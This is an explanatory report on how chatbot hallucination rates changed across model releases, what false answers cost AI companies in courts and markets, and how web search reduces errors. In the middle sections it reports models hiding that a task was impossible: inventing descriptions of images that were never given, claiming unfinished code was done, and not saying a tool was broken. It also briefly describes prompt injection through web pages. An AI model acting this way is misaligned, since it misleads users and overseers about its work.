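In ordinary use, 22% of o3's replies contained a major error, only slightly more than GPT-4o's 20.6%, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. Even against GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking had 77% fewer replies with a major error. The fast model had 44% fewer, and since ChatGPT's software chooses between the two, the typical user gets a rate somewhere in between. If it sent a quarter of requests to gpt-5-thinking and these were no harder than the rest, about 10% of replies would contain a major error, about half of GPT-4o's rate.

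o3 did much worse than GPT-4o on LongFact and biographies, but only a little worse in ordinary conversations. Search explains some of this difference, because o3 got 24.2% of its claims in biographies wrong without search and 5.7% with it. Search can't explain all of it, since o3 with search still made several times as many errors on LongFact as GPT-4o did from memory. The kind of request probably matters too, since LongFact and FActScore prompt a model to make many claims, while ordinary conversations include much else. The share of replies with a major error also leaves out small errors, and o3 may have made many of those.

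The conversations are the better guide to whether ChatGPT's customers saw fewer falsehoods in late 2025 than in 2024. The results from memory are closer to what developers see when they leave search off. Those developers got a reasoning model that was somewhat better than GPT-4o on biographies and SimpleQA, and no better on LongFact.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported that replies with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. This is true only with search, where the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%.

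GPT-5.2's improvement again depends on the baseline. According to Aigazine, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. The share of false claims also rose from 1.1% to 1.5% between those models, then fell to 0.8% with GPT-5.2. Measuring from GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1 shrinks GPT-5.2's improvement to between 16% and 21% for replies with search, but increases it for replies without search. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays figures from Mashable, gives error rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for GPT-5.1. The second figure matches the rate in OpenAI's announcement for answers without search. On that basis, GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer errors than GPT-5 without search.

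The ranges reflect differences between the published rates for GPT-5.2. The announcement implies 6.1% with search and 12.0% without. Aigazine gives 5.8% with search and the blog post gives 10.9% without, both citing OpenAI's documentation. The gap between the two rates without search is about as large as GPT-5.2's whole gain over GPT-5.1 without search.

In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out on the same day as the announcement, the company described the same model more soberly, as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. It also divided requests by subject and found that, with browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. That sounds like a solved problem, but a small share of false claims can still spoil many replies.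 If each claim has a chance *p* of being false, independently of the others, then a reply with *n* claims has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of containing at least one falsehood. With p = 0.8% and n = 20 this comes to about 15%. Errors tend to bunch together in particular replies, so the true figure is probably lower, but a lawyer who reads twenty claims a day from such a model should expect to meet a false one every week or two.

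Another problem with treating these releases as one series is that OpenAI's figure for the same product changed between them. It reported a major error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies in August 2025 and in 7.3% in December, on tests it described in nearly the same words. OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grader. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. The shift was larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so figures can be compared only within a single document.

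GPT-5.2 also did worse when the honest reply was that the task couldn't be done. OpenAI classes these failures as deception, but describing an image that nobody provided is hallucination by any ordinary definition. The first two columns below come from August 2025 and the last two from December, so the prompts may not be identical.

| Share of replies that hid the problem | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
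|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The higher figure for GPT-5.2 on missing images comes from prompts with strict format instructions, such as to output only an integer. OpenAI found that the model prioritized following the format over reporting that it couldn't see an image. This partly excuses the result, but businesses that feed a model's output into other software give such instructions, and an invented integer is harder to spot than an invented paragraph. OpenAI argues that some of the rise on coding tasks was benign, because the model tried to build the missing code from scratch instead of falsely reporting that it had finished.

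In real use the trend was the opposite. OpenAI gave early versions of its models to some of its users and had an automated monitor read the models' reasoning for signs of deception, a category that includes made-up facts and citations. It flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's traffic, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5.1's and slightly more than 1.6% of GPT-5's. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so the average could improve even while results in those cases got worse.

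### The models of 2026

Most people who use ChatGPT don't choose a model, so the default is the most important one to measure. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced its default, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial requests, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports a significant improvement on a third set of prompts, which represent the fact-heavy part of ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

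OpenAI picked these prompts because models are likely to get them wrong, and warns that the resulting rates don't reflect how often users meet errors. The relative improvements are more informative, but they depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. The default models had been getting worse on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 37.6, GPT-5.2 Instant 35.7 and GPT-5.3 Instant 32.9. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, which is 5.5 points above its predecessor but less than one point above GPT-5.1 Instant. HealthBench grades more than factual accuracy, so this doesn't prove that false medical claims had also been rising. But GPT-5.3 Instant looks like a weak baseline, and some of the 52.5% improvement may be recovery from an earlier decline, as it was after o3.

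One of OpenAI's examples in the announcement shows what such an improvement can look like. A user shows the model an incorrect attempt to solve √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks right. Both models begin by approving the working, then notice that its answer, x = 3, fails. GPT-5.3 Instant concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant goes back, finds the faulty step and reaches the true solution, (3 + √33)/2. OpenAI reasonably prefers the second reply. A grader that counts replies containing any error would probably fail both, but one that counts false claims could record a gain. The share of false claims can therefore fall faster than the share of replies that contain an error.

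OpenAI has also changed what it counts. In December 2025 it reported replies with at least one *major* error, and in May 2026 replies with any error. The stricter count is welcome, but it again means that earlier and later figures can't be compared directly.

OpenAI again used conversations that users had flagged to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user complained about. Astra did substantially better on both measures than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and the gains were largest at the settings where the model spends the least time reasoning. That matters commercially because quick replies are cheap to produce and many users never select maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which OpenAI measured GPT-5.2. Astra also improved where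 GPT-5.2 had slipped. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, and it failed to say that a search tool was unavailable ten times as often.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol, but doesn't name the test. If these rates come from the flagged conversations, they overstate how often ordinary users meet errors, since OpenAI expects much higher error rates on such conversations than in production. The Next Web adds that, at launch, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced its results, and that the company compared Astra only with its own earlier model. These figures don't show whether Anthropic or Google improved as quickly.

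### Which parts of the fall are secure

The figures on ordinary conversations come from prompts that outsiders can't see and a grader that OpenAI both built and checked. One way to judge how much this matters is to work out how lopsided the grader's mistakes would have to be to show a fall when the true rate hadn't changed.

The falls from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main are very probably real, though they may be smaller than reported. If o3 and gpt-5-thinking really made major errors equally often, the grader could only have reported 22% for o3 and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking by missing nearly four in five of gpt-5-thinking's errors while catching the same kinds of error in o3. It's hard to believe that any grader favours newer models that much. If GPT-4o and gpt-5-main were equally error-prone, the grader would have had to miss 44% of gpt-5-main's errors, which is less implausible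 but still a lot.

Grading errors could much more easily explain GPT-5.2's gain over GPT-5.1. With search, a grader that missed three in ten of GPT-5.2's errors would produce the same gain. Without search, the gain is practically zero, and missing one in eighteen would be enough.

SimpleQA is less vulnerable, because its questions are public and its grader rarely errs. On its 4,326 questions, gpt-5-thinking gave about 260 fewer wrong answers than o3, a fall from 46% to 40% that is far larger than chance would produce. This is the best-supported improvement in OpenAI's large reasoning models, and one of the smallest. The small models' much larger fall on SimpleQA is just as well supported, but it came entirely from abstaining more often.

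## What did false answers cost AI companies?

False answers can hurt an AI company by lowering its share price, embarrassing it into changing a product, getting it sued or putting customers off. Apart from a one-day fall in Google's share price, the costs with public figures are tiny for companies of this size, and the people who relied on the answers paid most of them. OpenAI's models became more accurate in 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't prove that false answers were costing the company money.

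| Date | Incident | Outcome | Cost, and who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Google advertises its Bard chatbot with a false claim | Shares in Google's parent company drop by almost 8% in a day | Shareholders: about $100 billion on paper |
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*: lawyers cite court cases that ChatGPT invented | Judge fines the lawyers | Two lawyers and their firm: $5,000 |
| Feb 2024 | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: an airline's chatbot misstates its refund rules | Tribunal finds for the passenger | Air Canada: about C$812 |
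| May 2024 | Google's AI Overviews recommend glue on pizza | Google restricts the feature but keeps it | Google: no known sum |
| May 2025 | *Walters v. OpenAI*: ChatGPT accuses a radio host of embezzlement | Judge rules for OpenAI | OpenAI: no damages |
| May 2026 | Munich: AI Overviews link two publishers to scams | Court bans the claims; Google reportedly settles later | Google: 80% of the legal costs under the ruling |
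| Sept 2026 | Aachen: Google's AI Mode ties a doctor to another man's criminal case | Court bans the claims; Google can still challenge the order | Google: up to €250,000 for each future violation |

### Share prices and embarrassment

When Google introduced Bard, its first competitor to ChatGPT, a sample reply credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004. After Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

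The error can explain only part of that fall. A day earlier, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and investors were already worried that Google was falling behind. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but its shares did not fall comparably when a researcher pointed them out a week later. Investors seem to have sold Alphabet shares mainly because Google looked unprepared. By mid-May, the shares were trading above their price before the mistake.

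In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary search results of its US users. Within days people were sharing overviews that recommended using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza and eating a small rock a day for good health. At the end of the month Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes. Google's software became better at recognising nonsensical questions, relied less on satire and forum posts, and showed fewer overviews where they weren't helpful.

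In this case, false answers clearly caused Google to change a product, and the change took about two weeks. But Google kept the feature and by October was extending it to more than 100 countries. The changes dealt with the kind of error people had been laughing at, which is a small part of what a search engine can get wrong.

### Lawsuits over false answers

The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. In February 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees, and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list this among the harms of hallucination, but point out that it happened before ChatGPT became popular, so the chatbot probably didn't use a large language model. The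 ruling still matters for companies that buy language models, because the tribunal made the business that deployed the chatbot pay for its mistake.

Mark Walters, a US radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She reasoned that OpenAI warned its users about errors, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. If other American judges follow her reasoning, a warning will protect AI companies from many such claims, at a much lower cost than making their models more accurate.

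The Munich I Regional Court (2026) rejected a similar defence on 28 May. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), none of the pages Google linked to made this connection. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that the overview read as a complete statement, with no hint that it might be unreliable. They also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the claims.

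Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the Munich ruling was a departure. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable if search engines had to check everything in advance. The Munich judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own words and saw no reason to extend this protection to it, because they thought people could manage well without AI Overviews.

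A court in Hamburg had set a milder rule in September 2025, in a case about invented customer complaints. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), Google isn't liable for every error under that rule, but must act once a company shows that a statement is false. Google can therefore wait for complaints and correct the errors that people prove, whereas the Munich rule makes it responsible for the false statement itself and so gives it a reason to prevent errors nobody has noticed yet.

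It's unclear which rule will prevail. The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google called the Munich errors "specific and narrow" and announced an appeal. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) cites a report by The Decoder that Google settled before a higher court ruled. In June a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another kind of search result, but in that trademark case the overview had accurately repeated other websites. In September a court in Aachen followed Munich. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may still consider the question, because a higher regional court in Hamm allowed an appeal in a related case under unfair-competition law.

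In Hamburg, Munich and Aachen, the victims had complained to Google before going to court. Google ignored the Hamburg complaint and, in the Munich judges' view, failed to respond properly to the publishers. The Aachen doctor sent a detailed explanation in late August, and in mid-September Google said it would do nothing. These cases may be unrepresentative, because disputes that Google settled by correcting the text would never reach a judge. But they suggest that, as late as 2026, individual complaints put little pressure on the company.

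None of these German orders awarded damages. They forbid Google to repeat a statement, with fines if it does. The earliest came in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, so they can't have caused the improvement up to that point. Companies may have anticipated such rulings, but OpenAI had just won the most prominent American case.

### Who paid for invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, chiefly because they had stood by the fake decisions. OpenAI was not a party to the case. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists it among the earliest of its kind.

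Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, records court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. He had found 206 by July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the November count at more than 2,000, including more than 800 that involved licensed lawyers. Most of the rest involved people representing themselves.

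This tenfold rise doesn't mean that models got worse, because many more people were using AI to prepare legal documents, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to check for fakes. Nobody knows how many filings written with AI went unchallenged, so Charlotin's count can't be turned into an error rate. It does show that courts still have to deal with fakes even though models have improved.

Most of the penalties are small. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest, $110,204, included the other side's legal fees. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a separate analysis that puts recorded penalties at more than $1.15 million in total. None of the rulings above ordered an AI company to pay damages. Even if AI companies had reimbursed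 all of these penalties, the total would hardly have affected their finances.

Fines also leave out much of the harm. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and kept filing fake citations after the judge warned him. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that because of this conduct the judge ruled against the lawyer's client by default in February 2026, and in October ordered the lawyer himself to pay $38,877.59. People without lawyers are even worse off. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, points out that many Americans turn to cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer, and calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them.

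Similar losses occur outside the courts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the consultancy Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government report after readers found made-up academic references in it. Deloitte bore that cost, along with whoever had to redo the work.

These losses could still put pressure on AI companies if the victims switched to a more accurate product, but they would need to know which products fail. In 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database records the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Among the entries that name a tool, Vaquill found ChatGPT in about 57, Claude in 14 and Gemini in five, but those numbers may simply reflect how many lawyers use each one. Paying for a specialist product doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since roughly 30 to 40 entries name software sold to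 lawyers.

Contracts also leave the cost of false answers with the customer. OpenAI's terms of use tell people to check its models' output before relying on it. For individual users in the United States, they limit the company's liability to $100 or the amount paid over the previous year, whichever is greater, so a lawyer with a $20 monthly subscription could recover at most about $240.

### Did buyers hold back?

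Lost sales may be the largest cost, but companies don't publish the contracts they failed to win. In a 2025 survey of businesses by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly a third of respondents reported harmful consequences from inaccurate AI output. Yet the share of organizations using AI in at least one part of their business rose from 78% to 88% in a year. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so its respondents may be more enthusiastic about AI than most businesses.

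Economists at the US Census Bureau, which has no such interest, asked firms that weren't planning to use AI for their reasons in a survey that ran from late 2023 into early 2024. The most common reason was that AI didn't apply to their business. Some of those firms may have had accuracy in mind, since a tool that invents facts is unsuitable for much bookkeeping, but few seem to have considered false answers their reason.

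Lawyers are the best test of whether false answers drove users away, because hallucination has had the most publicity in their profession. Hicks cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Law360's owner, LexisNexis, sells AI tools to lawyers, and summer associates don't decide what their firms buy. Still, a rise of that size during a wave of court penalties suggests that users kept using AI and treated false citations as a reason to check its output, or at least to be told to check it.

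AI companies may still have competed strongly on accuracy. A law firm can adopt AI enthusiastically yet choose the supplier with fewer errors. The surveys measure whether customers left the market, but an AI company worries at least as much about losing them to a rival.

### What the companies did about it

OpenAI was advertising accuracy before the judge in *Mata* imposed fines. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers in internal tests. Li and colleagues observe that OpenAI has often highlighted accuracy when announcing new models, and that Google did the same for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI also said that reducing factual errors was one of its aims in training GPT-5. Companies tend to advertise what they think customers want, so these claims are reasonable evidence of commercial pressure, independent of any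 lawsuits.

Some companies also sell reliability as an extra. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) mentions that Amazon's cloud business offers a filter that it says can catch over 75% of hallucinated responses, and that Anthropic publishes advice for developers on letting its models say "I don't know". OpenAI's developer guide discusses how much accuracy is "good enough" for a finished product, in both business and technical terms. Under this approach, each customer decides how many errors it can tolerate and how much to spend on reducing them.

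According to the same article, though, AI companies were putting speed and scale first. They were competing for users and top benchmark rankings, and dwelling on unreliability would have undercut their promises to investors. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios that companies have no real incentive to show how confident a model is: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders also said that people should be using AI twice as much, so he was not speaking as a critic of the industry.

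OpenAI's releases in 2025 are better evidence than the advertisements or the quotation. In April it released o3 despite the model's higher hallucination rate. It evidently thought better reasoning was worth the extra errors, or at least that they didn't justify a delay. GPT-5 reversed the rise in August. OpenAI seems to care about accuracy but to accept a bad result for a few months when a rival might otherwise get ahead.

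### Which errors carried a cost

False answers put more pressure on Google than on OpenAI. Google already had a trusted search business to protect, and it showed AI answers to people who had asked for ordinary results. It suffered the share price fall, the mockery and most of the German rulings. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as an experiment, with a warning, and won its main American case. Its largest incentive to reduce false answers was probably the prospect of selling to businesses, which is hard to observe from outside the company.

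The errors that caused trouble either were easy to spot, like advice to put glue on pizza, or harmed someone with a reason to complain, like a publisher that Google accused of fraud. Most false answers fit neither description. An analysis by the AI startup Oumi for the *New York Times*, cited by The Decoder, found that AI Overviews running on Google's Gemini 3 model answered 91% of questions correctly. The Decoder estimates that the remaining 9% amounts to millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale. Only a handful have led to a court order. Defamation law doesn't help people who are given the wrong opening hours or the wrong side effects of a medicine.

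In legal work, too, the penalties depend on which errors courts can detect. Legal Reader reports that 53% of the 3,609 errors in the separate analysis were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A judge's clerk can find a nonexistent case in minutes, and Hicks notes that the non-profit Free Law Project, where she works, offers a free tool for looking up citations. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes careful reading.

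Hicks also cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Lawyers who know the case well might catch this, but a client who loses because of it will probably never find out, so neither the lawyer nor the AI company will get a complaint.

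## How much did web search and retrieval contribute?

Web search removes between a third and a little over half of the serious errors that OpenAI's recent reasoning models make on ordinary requests, and most of their errors on short factual questions. On some legal and programming questions it removes none. ChatGPT couldn't search when it launched in 2022, so part of the improvement its users had seen by 2025 came from search. Researchers at Facebook, OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the work on the method, mostly before that launch, and companies put it into products within months afterward.

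### How retrieval works, and where it fails

A system with retrieval typically works in four steps:

1. The model, or a smaller program beside it, turns the user's request into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages or passages. For a company's private files, the software often uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
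3. The software adds these passages to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes.
4. The model answers from the passages and cites them.

Newer models repeat the first three steps. They read the results and decide whether to search again or open a page in full.

Search and retrieval help because the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are hard to recall, but copying a date from a page in the prompt is a pattern models see often in training.

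Retrieval can go wrong at every step. The search engine may return a bad page, as when Google's AI Overviews passed on advice to put glue on pizza. Someone may have planted instructions on the page to manipulate the model, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions. If a model has read private data from a connected service, such as a user's email, OpenAI limits its browsing to stored copies of web pages so that it can't leak the data through a live request.

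A model may find the right source and misreport it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, includes an example about SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the mistake.

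Search sometimes fails to give the model the passage it needs. Search services often return short extracts instead of whole pages, and the models that Fan and colleagues tested couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, although many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model in this position has only a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, which is enough to write a convincing sentence about the paper's contents.

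A model may also fail to search when it should. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions without search, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training text to make guessing worthwhile, while invented ones leave none. If a model decides for itself when to search, the same trace could lead it to answer without searching.

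### From question-answering contests to ChatGPT

Computer scientists were combining search with automatic question answering long before language models could write fluent text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran contests for question-answering programs from 1999. In 2017 Danqi Chen of Stanford and three researchers at Facebook published DrQA, which searched for relevant Wikipedia articles and picked out the words that answered a question.

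Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the modern method its name, often shortened to RAG. They worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, University College London and New York University. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages and paired a search component with a model that writes text. In one version, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

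p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few passages *z* that the search component ranks highest. The first factor is how relevant the search component thinks a passage is, and the second is how likely the writing model is to give the answer after reading that passage. If the right passage isn't among those few, the writing model has to fall back on what it remembers.

In an early test of retrieval's effect, Lewis and colleagues also had their system and a similar model without retrieval write quiz questions in the style of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Human judges found the question from the system with retrieval more factual in about 43% of pairs and the other model's question more factual in about 7%. In the rest, they saw no difference or disagreed. When the researchers replaced a 2016 copy of Wikipedia with a 2018 copy, the system's answers about who led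 which country changed accordingly, with no further training.

Google researchers had described a similar system, REALM, about three months earlier, so the idea would have been available even if Facebook had never published it.

OpenAI extended the method from Wikipedia to the open web with WebGPT (December 2021), a version of GPT-3 that could use a simplified browser to search Bing, follow links, scroll and save quotations for its answers. Safety was one of its builders' motives. Contractors first answered questions in the same browser, producing about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times, and OpenAI used their choices to train a second model that picked the best of many attempts. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the human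 demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the forum's most popular answers 69% of the time.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, followed in March 2022 with GopherCite, which had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Human raters found its answers plausible and properly supported 80% of the time on a set of questions people had typed into Google, and 67% of the time on the Reddit questions. When DeepMind let it decline the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. The researchers also showed that a supporting quotation doesn't guarantee a true answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

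The start-up Perplexity opened its answer engine in December 2022, and Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in February 2023. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing tool the following month, at first for a small group of testers. It withdrew the tool in July, because users could make it display the full text of web pages in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and brought it back in September. By the end of 2024 every registered user could search the web with ChatGPT. Two of the 2020 paper's researchers also took the method into business. Douwe Kiela co-founded Contextual AI, which sells retrieval systems to companies, and Patrick Lewis joined Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses.

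AI companies therefore did most of the development, building on public research into answering questions from documents. That fits the claim that markets reduce hallucination, but companies have reasons to add search even if nobody complains about false answers. A model's knowledge stops when its training does, and no model has memorised a customer's own files. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that it trained its models to "browse effectively for up-to-date information", and it treats hallucination mainly as a problem with answers from memory. Some of the improvement was probably a by-product of keeping chatbots up to date.

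### The same model with search on and off

Comparing successive products can't isolate the effect of search, because everything else about the model changes too. Testing the same model with and without search comes closer. The HalluHard figures below and the SimpleQA figure with search come from Fan and colleagues. The other figures come from OpenAI, some of them through press reports.

| Model | What the test counted | Without search | With search | Change |
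|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | Replies with a major error, ordinary conversations | 16.8% | 7.3% | −57% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Same | 12.7% | 8.8% | −31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Same | 12.0% | 6.1% | −49% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | False claims in biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | −73% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | False claims about objects (LongFact) | 1.4% | 0.8% | −43% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | SimpleQA questions it failed to answer correctly | 45% | 4.9% | −89% |
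| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unsupported content, HalluHard average | 60.0% | 30.2% | −50% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Unsupported content, HalluHard average | 53.8% | 38.2% | −29% |

The first three rows are the best guide to everyday use. They also suggest that answering from memory and answering with search are partly separate skills, because between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the error rate without search fell by about four points while the rate with search rose by one and a half. If search simply corrected the model's own errors, both rates should have fallen.

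Search makes the largest difference on SimpleQA, where a search version of GPT-4o gets 90% of the questions right and the newer GPT-5 Thinking gets 55% right from memory. But OpenAI's rules for choosing the questions favour search, because they left questions that are unusually hard to answer from memory and unusually easy to look up. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so a model that gets 95% right has almost no room left to improve, and Fan and colleagues regard the test as largely saturated for models that can search.

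Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, also concludes from Google's FACTS suite that search tools help. FACTS is weak evidence for this because its closed-book and search tests use different questions, which Google filtered in different ways. The gap between the two scores depends on those choices as well as on the usefulness of search.

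In long answers, how much search helps depends on the subject. Search removed almost three-quarters of GPT-5 Thinking's false claims in biographies but about 36% of those about general concepts, where its error rate without search was only 1.1%. For o4-mini, a small model from early 2025, search raised the error rate on concepts from 2.3% to 3.1%. Search adds less on well-documented subjects, and a weak model that reads several pages has more material to misreport.

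On biographies, search divided the number of errors by about four and the newer model divided it by about six, whichever is counted first. The error rate fell 23.2 points, from 24.2% of claims for o3 without search to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking with search. The share of those points credited to search depends on the order. If o3 gets search first, its rate drops to 5.7%, so search accounts for 18.5 points, or 80% of the fall. If the model changes first, the rate drops to 3.7% before search is added, so search accounts for only 2.7 points, or 12%. Neither order is the right one, so it makes more sense to compare the factors than the points.

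Even the factor of six overstates the newer model's improvement, because o3 was unusually bad at biographies. GPT-4o made only 1.5 times as many errors as the newer model, and on that comparison search looks like the larger contributor. However, this is only one kind of question, and biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are easy to look up.

Adding search accounts for part of the difference in hallucination between the ChatGPT of 2022 and that of 2024. It can't explain the falls in hallucination rates that OpenAI announced with GPT-5, because both the old and the new models had access to search in OpenAI's test on ordinary conversations. Better use of search may explain some of those falls.

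### Harder questions, with citations to check

Fan and three colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland and research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half concern papers with more than 1,000. The medical guidelines include those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.

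A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then splits the answers into claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support what the model wrote. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

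| Share judged hallucinated | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

The averages in the earlier table hide most of this variation. They also mix units, since the first three columns count claims and the last counts replies. Search helped both models a great deal on research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus on programming, where both rates rose by amounts small enough to be chance.

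Search may help little with the legal questions because finding a rule is often easier than applying it. In one question, a mechanic on trial for assault calls a witness to testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic said he was about to visit his mother in a distant city. A model can look up the rules on hearsay in seconds, but it still has to work out whether they allow the testimony. Reasoning made more difference to GPT-5.2's results here than search did. Its rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on, though more reasoning didn't consistently help.

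Fan and colleagues break down the errors on research questions further.

| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
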